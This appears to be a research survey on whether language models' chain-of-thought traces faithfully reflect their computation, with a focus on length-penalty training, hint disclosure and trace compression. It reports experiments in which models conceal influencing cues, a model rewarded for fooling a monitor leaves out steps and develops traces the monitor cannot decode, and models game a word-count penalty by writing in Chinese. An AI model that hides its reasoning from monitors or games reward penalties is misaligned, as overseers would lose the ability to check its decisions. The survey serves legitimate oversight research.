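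They also found that the training questions were always about the last quantity in the chain of calculations, so a model that simply worked towards the end of the chain would seem to be selecting the relevant steps. They therefore kept the text of each problem and asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, they might ask about the salivary glands, which makes the last two steps unnecessary. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in a version with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all the unnecessary steps were part of the calculation for the original question.

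The paper concludes that minimality is a property of how the questions are posed, which seems too strong. Even in the harder version, about 90% of the correctly answered problems were solved without unnecessary steps, so the model did adjust to the new question most of the time. The errors do show that habit from training explains part of what looked like planning, and that the usual test questions can't be used to determine how large that part is.

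### Mazes and the case against reading traces as thoughts

The experiment with swapped traces follows earlier work on mazes by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A* takes the open cell $n$ with the lowest value of

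$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. Each time the algorithm adds a cell to its list of candidates or closes one, it prints a line with the cell's position and both costs. The format comes from *Beyond A* (2024), which used such traces to teach transformers to plan.

A model trained on correct traces for loop-free mazes solved 79.9% of new loop-free mazes, and 97.7% of its correct paths came with valid traces. A model trained on cave-like mazes solved 56.2%, and 81.1% of its correct paths came with valid traces. When the researchers trained the models on traces swapped between mazes, the solve rates rose to 83.3% and 89.1%. Unlike in the arithmetic experiment, training without traces worked poorly, and the model solved only 10% of the loop-free mazes.

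It is unclear why unrelated traces help so much. They may act as filler that gives the model extra forward passes, or the model may learn general facts about grids by predicting the traces during training. A replay experiment could help separate these explanations. If the trained model still found the path with its trace cut, the benefit would come mainly from training.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised the cave model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On familiar mazes, the model wrote longer traces when A* needed more steps (a rank correlation of 0.98). On an unfamiliar type of maze the correlation was 0.02, so a short trace on an unfamiliar problem is poor evidence that the problem needed little work.

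Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue from such results that people should stop treating the tokens before an answer as thoughts. In their view, these tokens work as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and such an addition need not be readable. If a passage does make sense to a person, that may be an accident of training on human text. They also report a user study in which traces, and summaries of traces, made people more willing to accept answers, right or wrong. They recommend checking the solution itself rather than the trace.

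Their claim is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns what an end user can learn from reading a trace, and it leaves room for research into how the tokens help the model. It also doesn't cover summaries written afterwards, which they regard as a separate kind of text.

Training on swapped traces proves that a model *can* succeed without meaningful text, but not that a model trained on meaningful text ignores the meaning. In the same experiments, content mattered a great deal once the arithmetic problems became too long to solve without writing. At 15 operations, the clean model scored 98.8% and the swapped one 19.9%. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid of fixed size, whereas harder arithmetic needs a longer series of dependent steps.

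The maze result is also weaker in a larger model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned from ordinary text, on loop-free mazes. On a different type of maze with long corridors, it solved 99.3% after training on correct traces, compared with 78.2% after training on solutions alone and 76.6% after training on swapped traces. When the model trained on correct traces found a correct path, its trace was always valid. On one cave-like type of maze, however, the version trained on solutions alone did best, and Qwen3-8B may also have seen maze problems before. Still, these figures hardly support the view that the content of a trace is irrelevant.

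The reply narrows the claim, but a correct answer and a tidy trace still do not establish that the trace is valid, especially on problems harder than those in training. On problems with 23 operations, a reader who checked only the sums would have accepted more than half of the invalid traces that accompanied correct answers.

### Deleting the steps during training

A swapped trace hides the working behind irrelevant text. In 2024, Deng and colleagues introduced a way to remove the text altogether, which they called implicit chain of thought. Training starts with full written working. At each stage, the researchers delete a few more tokens from the beginning of the trace, until the model sees only the question and the answer. (Coconut, a design that reasons with latent tokens, follows a similar schedule.)

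*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a model trained this way. The model had only two layers, with four attention heads in each, and multiplied pairs of four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. A network with the same architecture trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right, and so did one with 12 layers.

The written working for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360 = 408, with one line for each digit of the second number. Bai and colleagues looked for something else in the hidden states. Suppose both numbers are written with the last digit first, so that $a_0 = 2$, $a_1 = 1$, $b_0 = 4$ and $b_1 = 3$. Each digit of the product then comes from a column sum plus the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

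$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}$$

For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The third gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4. Reading the digits from last to first gives 408.

A probe recovered these column sums much more accurately from the successful model's hidden states than from the failed model's. The attention patterns suggest that the successful model computed the sums across two layers. In the first layer, each head attended to a pair of digits, and the model stored their product at an earlier position in the text. In the second layer, heads collected the products needed for the current column. When the researchers changed single digits of the question, the successful model's output digits responded as this method requires, while the failed model's middle digits did not.

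So the model encodes intermediate results, but the deleted text would not accurately describe how it computes them. The training traces multiplied the whole first number by one digit at a time, whereas the trained model computes products of single digits in parallel and combines them by column. As an account of the model's reasoning, the restored line "48 + 360 = 408" would be valid and sufficient, but it would describe a different procedure from the one the model uses.

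The failed network had the same two layers, so its failure was not due to a lack of depth. Bai and colleagues found that ordinary training got stuck before the network learned to connect distant digits. When they added a training signal that made the hidden states predict the column sums, a model learned the task perfectly with no written steps. A sharp loss of accuracy without a trace can therefore mean that training never found a way to do the task without written steps, even though the network has room for one. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes part of this account and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a single line. A model with 321 parameters was enough to do the multiplication when the digit products were laid out in a grid.

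Models can arrange hidden steps in different ways. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the task is to multiply a set of numbers that are each 1 or −1. For eight numbers, a written trace would list seven products one after another, while the internalised version multiplies in pairs, one round per layer, and needs three layers. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), models learned to track a machine that moves between a fixed set of states, and deleting steps from the beginning of the trace sometimes worked even with a single layer. A one-layer model can't compute each state of the machine in a separate layer, and the paper suggests that it instead spreads the work across the width of its hidden states. A researcher who searches layer by layer for the deleted steps could miss such a computation completely.

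According to the survey *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a 2024 study used probes to look for intermediate results inside models that answer without writing out their steps. It found them in models trained to work this way, but hardly at all in models only prompted to answer directly.

### From small tasks to large models

Training a small model from scratch on one kind of problem can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens in a large model trained on human text, where words already have meanings and the same trace format serves thousands of tasks. Puduppully and colleagues state this limitation of their own results.

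There is some evidence that a trace and its answer can also differ in correctness in less artificial settings. The researchers cite an earlier study in which people graded the steps of solutions to ordinary school problems. Training that rewarded only the final answer produced about as many correct answers as training that rewarded each step, but more of those answers rested on wrong steps. The researchers also describe work on question answering in which correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems.

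The small experiments provide much less evidence about whether a large model's valid traces describe its computation. The checker compares the text with the problem and does not use the hidden states. The researchers in the multiplication study did examine the hidden states, but they had to know the arithmetic well enough to guess that the model might be using column sums. For most questions people ask a large model, nobody has a similar list of quantities to look for.

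## Models trained to reason briefly

A model that learns to write less and still answers as well as before may have dropped text that didn't contribute to its answers. It may also have moved steps it used to write out into its hidden states, or it may reason as it always did and stop sooner. If it only stops sooner, the remaining lines are as informative as they were, but if it has moved steps into its hidden states, those lines show a smaller part of the whole computation. In the small experiments, researchers could look for the hidden steps because they knew every step in advance. With a large reasoning model, they mostly have to infer them from what the training rewards, where the trace stops, and cues they plant in the question.

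### What a length penalty removes

The simplest reward with a length penalty is

$$R = \text{correct} - \lambda \times \text{length},$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, length is the number of tokens in the trace, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. The training program samples several answers to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that a passage of $m$ tokens raises the chance of a correct answer by $\Delta$. Keeping it gains $\Delta$ and costs $\lambda m$, so training favours dropping it whenever $\Delta < \lambda m$.

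If $\lambda$ is 0.0001 per token, a 300-token check incurs a penalty of 0.03, so it increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points. A 10-token line containing a product that the model cannot get any other way incurs a penalty of only 0.001, so training should easily preserve it.

This rule does not depend on what a passage explains. $\Delta$ is near zero for a check that never finds an error, for the line "5 × 8 = 40" in a model that can work out 40 without writing it, and for a remark that Carmen's friend puts the total at 75, if the guess would sway the model whether or not the model mentioned it. The penalty discourages all three kinds of text, and the reward is the same whichever kind the model drops.

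Real penalties differ in where they apply the pressure. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three of them on the same training problems. ThinkPrune cuts every training answer off at a fixed number of tokens before marking it, so an answer that already fits the limit is under no further pressure. L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 1000 tokens", and takes off points for missing it in either direction. The group length penalty compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same question. If $|y_i|$ is the answer's length and $n_{\min}$ and $n_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest in the group, the adjustment is proportional to

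$$0.5 - \frac{|y_i| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}.$$

Correct answers of 400, 700 and 1,000 tokens would score 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short. Because each answer's length is scored relative to the others, the scoring favors shorter answers no matter how short they already are. If the answers shrink to between 40 and 100 tokens, the shortest still earns the full bonus.

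CRISP, with its concise teacher and uninstructed student, uses neither a reward nor correct answers. For a problem $x$ and the student's own solution $y$, the training loss adds up the gap between their probabilities at each token, where only the teacher sees the conciseness instruction $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

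Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\bar\theta}$ is the teacher, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart their probabilities are. If the student has just written "= 70" and gives "Wait" a 30% chance of coming next, while the teacher gives it 5%, training sharply lowers the student's probability. If the student gives the next digit of a sum 95% and the teacher gives it 97%, training changes almost nothing. The student's weights replace the teacher's at regular intervals, and the new teacher is even briefer under the same instruction.

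CRISP therefore removes what the model would leave out if asked to be brief, without checking whether that text contributed to the answer. Training on only the first 1,000 tokens of each solution gave results comparable to training on up to 30,000, although many solutions cut at 1,000 tokens can't have reached an answer. Qwen3-14B's traces shrank most on the easier problems, by up to 56% on MATH-500, compared with 38% on AIME 2024 and 32% on AIME 2025, where accuracy also dropped modestly. The paper's proof that the method shortens traces less on hard problems assumes that the teacher's and student's predictions differ less on the tokens a solution needs.

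It also proves a lower bound on the trained model's accuracy, but the bound is too weak to be much use here, so the evidence that accuracy survives is experimental. The bound subtracts $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the divergence added up over the whole solution, so it guarantees nothing once $\epsilon$ reaches 2. A 4,000-token solution reaches that with an average divergence of only 0.0005 per token.

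### Less work, hidden work or an earlier stop

If a model stays accurate after training shortens its traces, the removed text might not have contributed to its answers, or the model might now do the same computation in its hidden states. A drop in accuracy is more informative. In a small-model experiment in the appendix of *Selective Latent Thinking*, trace length on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The model solved about a third fewer problems with the shorter traces, so some of the removed text had probably carried computation that the model did not learn to do without writing it out.

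Length is probably not the only reason for the lower accuracy. The Llama model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to write its steps got 59.4% right on similar problems with about 25 tokens of working. The comparison is rough because the models and training differ, but it suggests that a short trace must keep the tokens that hold the intermediate results. Training may also have damaged the model in other ways. A replay experiment could test this by giving the briefer model one of the original long traces. If its accuracy recovered, the missing text would be the likely cause.

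Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report a clearer case of a model leaving work out of its trace in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, although brevity was not the aim. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while a second model, the monitor, read each trace and predicted whether the answer would be right. The reward was higher for correct answers and also when the monitor predicted failure. The model learned to leave steps out, and its responses shrank from about 150 tokens to about 100. It still solved almost 60% of the equations, compared with nearly 100% when it was rewarded only for correct answers.

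Preliminary tests had indicated that models of this size need written working to solve these equations. The trained model therefore appeared to be doing some of the omitted steps in its hidden states and failing at others. The researchers inferred this from the gaps in the text and did not use a probe to look for the missing numbers.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tested whether a lower-effort run is just a higher-effort run stopped earlier. They used OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which are trained with low, medium and high reasoning effort settings. If a low-effort run finished after 400 tokens, for example, they cut the high-effort run on the same question at 400 tokens, closed its reasoning, and checked which answer letter the model then gave the highest probability. They did this for 198 graduate science questions from GPQA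 Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broader set with up to ten options per question. In all eight comparisons, the finished lower-effort runs were more accurate than the cut higher-effort runs, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points.

To test whether lower effort fits more reasoning into each token, the researchers stopped all runs at 512 tokens and grouped the pairs by which runs had already finished. Lower effort was ahead by 2.8 to 19.0 points overall. The largest positive contribution in every comparison, between 3.4 and 15.8 points, came from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, and no accuracy difference within that group was clearly different from zero.

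So most of the advantage came from stopping. If low effort moved steps into the hidden states, its unfinished traces should be further along than high-effort traces after the same number of tokens, but they were not consistently further along. This is fairly weak evidence against hidden work, because the questions that neither run has finished by 512 tokens tend to be harder. The traces also differ in more than length. Low-effort traces contain more digits and operators and fewer mentions of alternative strategies, and a classifier could identify the effort setting from the first 64 tokens with 0.70 accuracy.

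Stopping early has drawbacks, because high effort can be more accurate when allowed to finish, and finished runs tend to be confident in their answers, even wrong ones. Between 20.9% and 36.0% of the finished lower-effort runs gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort runs cut off at the same point.

Prompting for brevity gave a different pattern. Announcing a token limit in the prompt shortened Qwen3-14B's traces by 12% to 17%, with no consistent gain in accuracy at matched points. The size of the limit had little influence on how much the model wrote. Raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens only lengthened the median trace on GPQA Diamond from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Yet the model did encode the limit. At the end of the prompt, a readout of the hidden states recovered the exact limit with a balanced accuracy of 0.938, though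 this accuracy mostly fell to chance after the reasoning began.

Another prompt asked for concise reasoning and an early usable answer. It raised MMLU-Pro accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which both runs were unfinished, so this prompt did change the reasoning and not only when it stopped. By 2,048 tokens, the gain was no longer clear.

Carlon and colleagues also tested whether the text before the cut mattered. When they replaced it with reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by 18.1 points for gpt-oss-20b and 17.8 for Qwen3-14B. Shuffled or random tokens of the same length lowered accuracy less, so the other question's reasoning seems to have misled the models, in addition to the harm from losing their own. These results support the broad claim that the models use the trace, but they do not identify which lines the answer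 depends on or show that the models performed the computations written in them.

### Whether brief traces still mention influences

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual form of the hint test, although Turpin and colleagues had added biasing hints to prompts in 2023. A typical hint is a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. Both groups found that traces often don't mention a hint that changed the answer. Chen and colleagues also found that traces mentioning the hint tended to be shorter, but we can't infer from this pattern within one model's answers what happens when training shortens all of its traces.

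Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with each of the three length rewards, then tested them on quite different tasks. The training problems contained no cue to acknowledge or conceal, so any change in disclosure on the test tasks is a side effect of the mathematics training.

In one test, the model advised a user on questions such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy, while the user's political views appeared elsewhere in the input. A monitor read only the trace and decided whether those views had influenced the answer. The monitor was scored from 0 to 1 on how well it caught real influence and avoided false alarms. Its score for each trained model was at most 0.08 lower than for the same model before training, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's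 profile and related the answer to it.

The other test used 150 medical exam questions with a misleading sentence, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models. But they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models under L1's tightest target of 512 tokens, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

The heavily shortened traces failed in two ways. In Qwen3-8B, the share of responses whose trace left out the cue rose from 6% to 40%, and the model instead argued for the same wrong option on clinical grounds. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with a conclusion the model had reached itself, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A search for the word "colleagues" would have counted them as disclosing the cue.

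Absolute trace length was a poor guide to these losses. Under the 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83. The loss correlated with how much training had shortened a model's traces relative to their original length (a correlation of 0.68). A reader therefore cannot tell how much a 400-token trace is likely to leave out without knowing how long the model's traces were before that training.

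### Predicting the model's next answer

Disclosing one cue is a small part of completeness. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether a trace helps an outsider to predict what the model will do in a similar case. A predictor sees the model's answer to one question and guesses its answer to a related one, first without the trace and then with it. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the trace and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

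$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% has closed 30% of the gap to perfect prediction, and scores 0.3.

This score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and training. For Olmo3-7B under L1, traces became about 70% shorter and the score dropped from 38.4% to about 21%. The main cause was usually that the trained models gave less consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly, rather than that the traces were missing text. An explanation can't make random variation in answers predictable. Changes in consistency tracked changes in the score closely (0.87), while changes in length tracked them only weakly (0.46).

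When asked to predict diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic glucose, about half for prediabetic glucose, and a quarter for normal glucose. Its traces still described prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

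Each of those traces could in principle be a true record of its own run and still be a poor summary of the model, because the model's decisions now vary from run to run. Shortening traces does not have to cause this variation. With the group length penalty, Qwen3-8B's traces became 65% shorter and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

More worryingly, reading the trace made the predictors less accurate on pairs of questions to which the model gives different answers. Their accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points even before any training for brevity, and by a further 3 to 8 points after it in 10 of the 15 combinations. In one pair, two patients differed only in genetic risk. For the first patient, the original Olmo3-7B wrote that glucose was the main factor and genetic risk mattered little, yet the second patient's higher genetic risk changed its answer.

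### Do the studies disagree?

Other studies seem to give conflicting answers. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) both trained models with a length penalty. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues of OpenAI, 2025) compared longer and shorter traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty and had another model grade the traces. The table gives MacDermott's and Kaufmann's findings as summarised by Lewis-Lim and colleagues.

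| Study | What made traces shorter | What the researchers measured | Result for shorter traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Three length rewards | Detecting a user's influence | Little change |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Three length rewards | Detecting a misleading medical cue | Clearly worse only under the tightest target |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Penalty on word count | Monitorability | No consistent effect |
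| Kaufmann and colleagues | Penalty above a fixed length, in toy tasks | Monitorability | Worse |
| Anwar and colleagues | Length penalty on GPT-OSS-120B | Graded coverage and legibility | Worse, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on GPQA Diamond |
| Guan and colleagues | Comparison of longer and shorter traces | Monitorability | Less informative to monitors |

Much of the conflict between the studies arises because they measured different things. A grader who checks for every step will mark a trace down if any is missing, while a monitor looking for a cue needs only one sentence that mentions it. Shortening a trace can therefore remove steps without removing the disclosure. The OpenAI comparison addresses a separate question, whether longer traces give monitors more information. Even if they do, that would not show that training a model to write shorter traces makes it disclose less, because the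 long and short traces may also differ in the question, the model or the effort setting.

The kind of cue probably matters too. A user's political views are relevant to advice for that user, so there is a reason to mention them in the trace. An exam question already supplies clinical facts that the model can use to argue for the wrong option, so the colleagues' opinion is easy to leave out when tokens are scarce. MacDermott and colleagues' models also learned to get around the word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because a counter that splits text at spaces finds few words there.

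Experiments disagree on whether training a model to reason briefly reduces disclosure. Informal experiments with small open models found more disclosure after training with a length penalty, even in traces shortened at least as much as under L1's tightest target. The increase appeared when a judge required the trace to give the hint as a reason for the answer, but not when a keyword search counted any mention of the hint, including mentions followed by a promise to think independently. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' monitor also checked for influence rather than mere mention, yet it found less disclosure under heavy compression. The two sets of experiments differ in the questions, the cues and the form of the penalty, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time, so developers cannot yet predict whether disclosure will rise or fall in a new model.

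A common objection to all such results is that a hint test detects only omission. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argued that a trace may leave out the cue and still be true in every line and sufficient for the answer. A trace that mentions the cue may also be wrong about everything else. The first point matters less when someone is reading the trace to catch outside influences, because omitting the influence is then the failure that matters. The medical traces also did more than omit, since those that cited colleagues as confirmation were misleading about why the model chose its answer. The monitor's question was broad enough to catch this.

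A model can admit in one sentence that it used a hint, while a full account of a diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A model under pressure to be brief can include that sentence and still leave out its working. Good results on hints are therefore no evidence that the arithmetic in a short trace is complete, or that the model did the arithmetic as written.

### Rewarding traces that predict the output

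If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to reverse the damage. In their paper on information theory, Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the mutual information between a trace $Z$ and the output $O$ that follows it, given the prompt $X$. Let $Y$ be a property of the output that a monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Then

$$\underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X)}_{\text{all shared information}} = \underbrace{I(Z;Y \mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(Z;O \mid X,Y)}_{\text{about anything else}}.$$

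The left side is all the information the trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. Only the first term on the right helps the monitor. The rest might concern details such as the names of the variables in the program. If the left side is zero, the trace cannot help the monitor, but a large value does not guarantee that it will.

To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample $n$ traces and outputs for the same prompt and check how probable each output $o_i$ is after its own trace $z_i$, compared with its average probability after all the traces in the group:

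$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Suppose that a model answers Carmen's problem four times, giving 70 three times and 75 once. The reward does not depend on whether an answer is right. The answer 75 has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.02 after each of the others, so its average probability across the four traces is 0.24. If the answer is a single token, the trace that led to 75 gets a reward of $\log(0.9/0.24) \approx 1.32$. If 70 has a probability of 0.95 after the three traces that led to it and 0.05 after the fourth, each of those three gets about 0.27. If all four traces made 70 equally likely, those three would get a reward of zero, however well they explained the sum.

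In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues used this reward to repair a model they had first degraded. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a length penalty, which lowered its average grade on GPQA Diamond from 3.794 to 3.480. The grade combines legibility with coverage, which measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. They then trained the degraded model with the mutual-information reward, concentrating it on the least informative traces. A separate penalty discouraged changes in which outputs follow a given trace, so that the model could not easily turn its words into a private code.

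On GPQA Diamond, this recovered 56.3% of the lost grade while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME, again keeping most of the savings. The model had changed and began to write some of what it had been leaving out. A compressor working only on the recorded text could not have restored that missing information.

Coverage is close to sufficiency, and a grader can judge it without knowing how the model worked. The paper also has some evidence on use. The researchers cut traces at successive points, sampled continuations, and looked for passages that shifted the probability of the trace's own final answer by more than 0.10. Before compression, 41.9% of the traces on GPQA Diamond contained at least one such passage. Compression shortened the average trace from 70.8 sentences to 24.1 and lowered the share to 37.4%. The repair raised the share to as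 much as 41.9%, with an average of 34.8 sentences. The uncertainty ranges overlap a good deal, so the changes in the share may be noise.

The length penalty seems to have removed influential text along with the rest. The share of influential passages fell from 29.0% to 26.4%. If the penalty had deleted only sentences with no influence, that share should have risen substantially. The model must therefore have reached its answers in fewer influential steps or done some of the work elsewhere.

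A trace can also earn a high mutual-information reward without showing other readers how the model reached its answer, because the model that wrote the trace is the one that reads it. In one run of the earlier equation experiment, which also rewarded the model for misleading the monitor, the model developed traces that the monitor could not decode. That run had by far the highest estimate of mutual information, although the model also became much worse at solving equations. Readable traces can have the same problem. Suppose a friend's guess leads the model to write 5 × 9 = 45 and then 75. The trace predicts the model's answer almost perfectly and earns a high reward when other samples say 70, but it never mentions the friend.

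## Traces compressed after the fact

Compression leaves the original model unchanged, so anyone who has kept the long trace can compare it with the short one to see what was removed. The information bound implies that a compressor working only from the text cannot add information about how the model reached its answer. What it removes depends on its rule, and the rules in this section mostly favour text that makes the answer predictable, which is not always the text that influenced the model's answer.

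### Deleting tokens by score

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, give every token in a recorded trace an importance score and keep a chosen fraction of the tokens from the top of the ranking. One candidate score was the token's surprise value,

$$I(x_i) = -\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

which is high when a language model would not have predicted the token from the text before it. This score tends to mark the ends of sentences as unimportant, because the text is easier to predict there, and in a worked sum the end of the sentence is often where the result stands. They chose LLMLingua-2 instead, a small classifier that reads the text in both directions and estimates the probability that a token is important. Its developers trained it on labels from GPT-4.

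One problem asks for Leo's age, given that Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26. The pruned trace contains strings such as "Deanna 26 Marcus five younger 26 - 5 21". Pruning keeps most of the numbers and equations, removes most words like "so" and "since", and leaves the number of steps unchanged.

LLMLingua-2 has no access to the reasoning model's hidden states and would give the same text the same scores no matter who wrote it. Its scores are therefore not evidence of which tokens the reasoning model used.

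To test the pruned traces, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct went from 313 to 181 tokens per problem on GSM8K and lost less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 213 to 113 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 78.2%. Cutting that model off at about half its usual length reduced its accuracy to 7.0%. The fine-tuning figures describe retrained models that now write short traces directly, and they show that pruned text is good training material. However, *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) reports that models trained this way can lose the ability to end their reasoning properly, apparently because the pruning removes tokens they need to do so.

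Xia and colleagues also argue that pruned traces remain interpretable, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can restore the full text from them. In their example, the restored version for Leo's age includes the formulas M = D − 5 and L = 2M. The original contained neither formula, but went straight to 26 − 5 = 21 and said in words that Leo was twice as old as Marcus. The restored algebra is correct, and a reader without the original could not tell that the first model never wrote it. The pruned text was therefore enough for a reader able to fill the gaps, but Llama wrote a new solution instead of recovering the original.

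A later method uses a reasoning model's own probabilities. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, try deleting each token in turn and remove the one whose loss does least damage to

$$\log P(R_K, A \mid Q),$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer and $R_K$ the tokens still left in the trace. Then they repeat the search on what remains. A 300-token trace takes 300 trials for the first deletion and 299 for the next, so the method is practical only for fairly short traces. Llama-2-7B learned more from traces pruned in this way than from TokenSkip's at the same length, on school arithmetic, harder mathematics and a mixed set of subjects.

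They sorted the tokens of 1,000 arithmetic traces by function to see what the method kept. It kept equations and symbols far longer than average. It removed pronouns early, and it removed arithmetic written in words sooner than arithmetic written in symbols. It removed text that narrated or organised the reasoning at close to the average rate.

These ranks depend on which model does the pruning and which tokens have already been cut. When the weaker Llama-2-7B did the pruning, it kept the names of people and things instead of cutting them early. Ranks computed on the full trace also predicted later deletions worse than ranks recomputed during pruning. This makes sense because if a trace states the number 40 twice, either copy is expendable only while the other remains.

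Singh and Hakkani-Tür think the model itself encodes which tokens matter. A small network given only the amount of attention each token received predicted the effect of deleting that token, with a correlation of 0.88 on 1,000 new examples. Part of this correlation may arise because attention patterns could reveal whether a token is a digit or a pronoun, which alone would predict some of the ranking. The finding concerns the importance of written tokens, not the results of unwritten steps. Singh and Hakkani-Tür explicitly decline to treat the ranks as causal explanations of the model's internal computation.

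### Rewriting by a second model

*C3oT* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to shorten traces as much as it could while keeping the key information. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The original trace computes 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. The shortened trace gives the results, 24 clips in May and 72 altogether, without the operations.

They then trained LLaMA-2-Chat-7B in three ways and tested it on GSM8K:

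| Traces in training | Accuracy | Reduction in trace length |
|---|---|---|
| Long only | 37.4% | – |
| Short only | 31.0% | 59% |
| Both, with an instruction to be detailed or brief | 36.9% when told to be brief | 57% |

The last two models write about equally short traces, but the one that also trained on long traces is almost six points more accurate. Any benefit from the long traces must come either from which short steps it writes or from computation it doesn't write down. Some of the gain may also come from extra training, since this model saw every problem in two versions.

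Kang and colleagues relied on GPT-4's judgement of what was key. ConMax replaces that judgement with a reward. Hu and colleagues set two criteria for a compressed trace. *Predictive fidelity* means that it keeps enough information to lead to the correct answer, and *reasoning validity* means that it remains a coherent and logical line of thought. Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the original trace, $\hat z$ the compressed one and $y$ the answer. A frozen reasoning model with probabilities $p_\phi$ supplies a score for each criterion:

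$$S_{\text{ans}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_i \log p_\phi(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, \hat z), \qquad S_{\text{think}} = \frac{1}{|\hat z|}\sum_j \log p_\phi(\hat z_j \mid \hat z_{<j}, x)$$

The reward is $S_{\text{ans}} + \beta S_{\text{think}}$, with $\beta = 1.2$ in the main experiments.

Neither score includes the original trace $z$. The compressor reads $z$ under instructions to condense it, and a small penalty discourages it from drifting from its initial behaviour. But a trace that the compressor invented would earn the same reward as an identical one that it extracted from $z$. The validity score measures how likely the frozen model would have been to write the compressed trace, not whether the trace's logic is sound.

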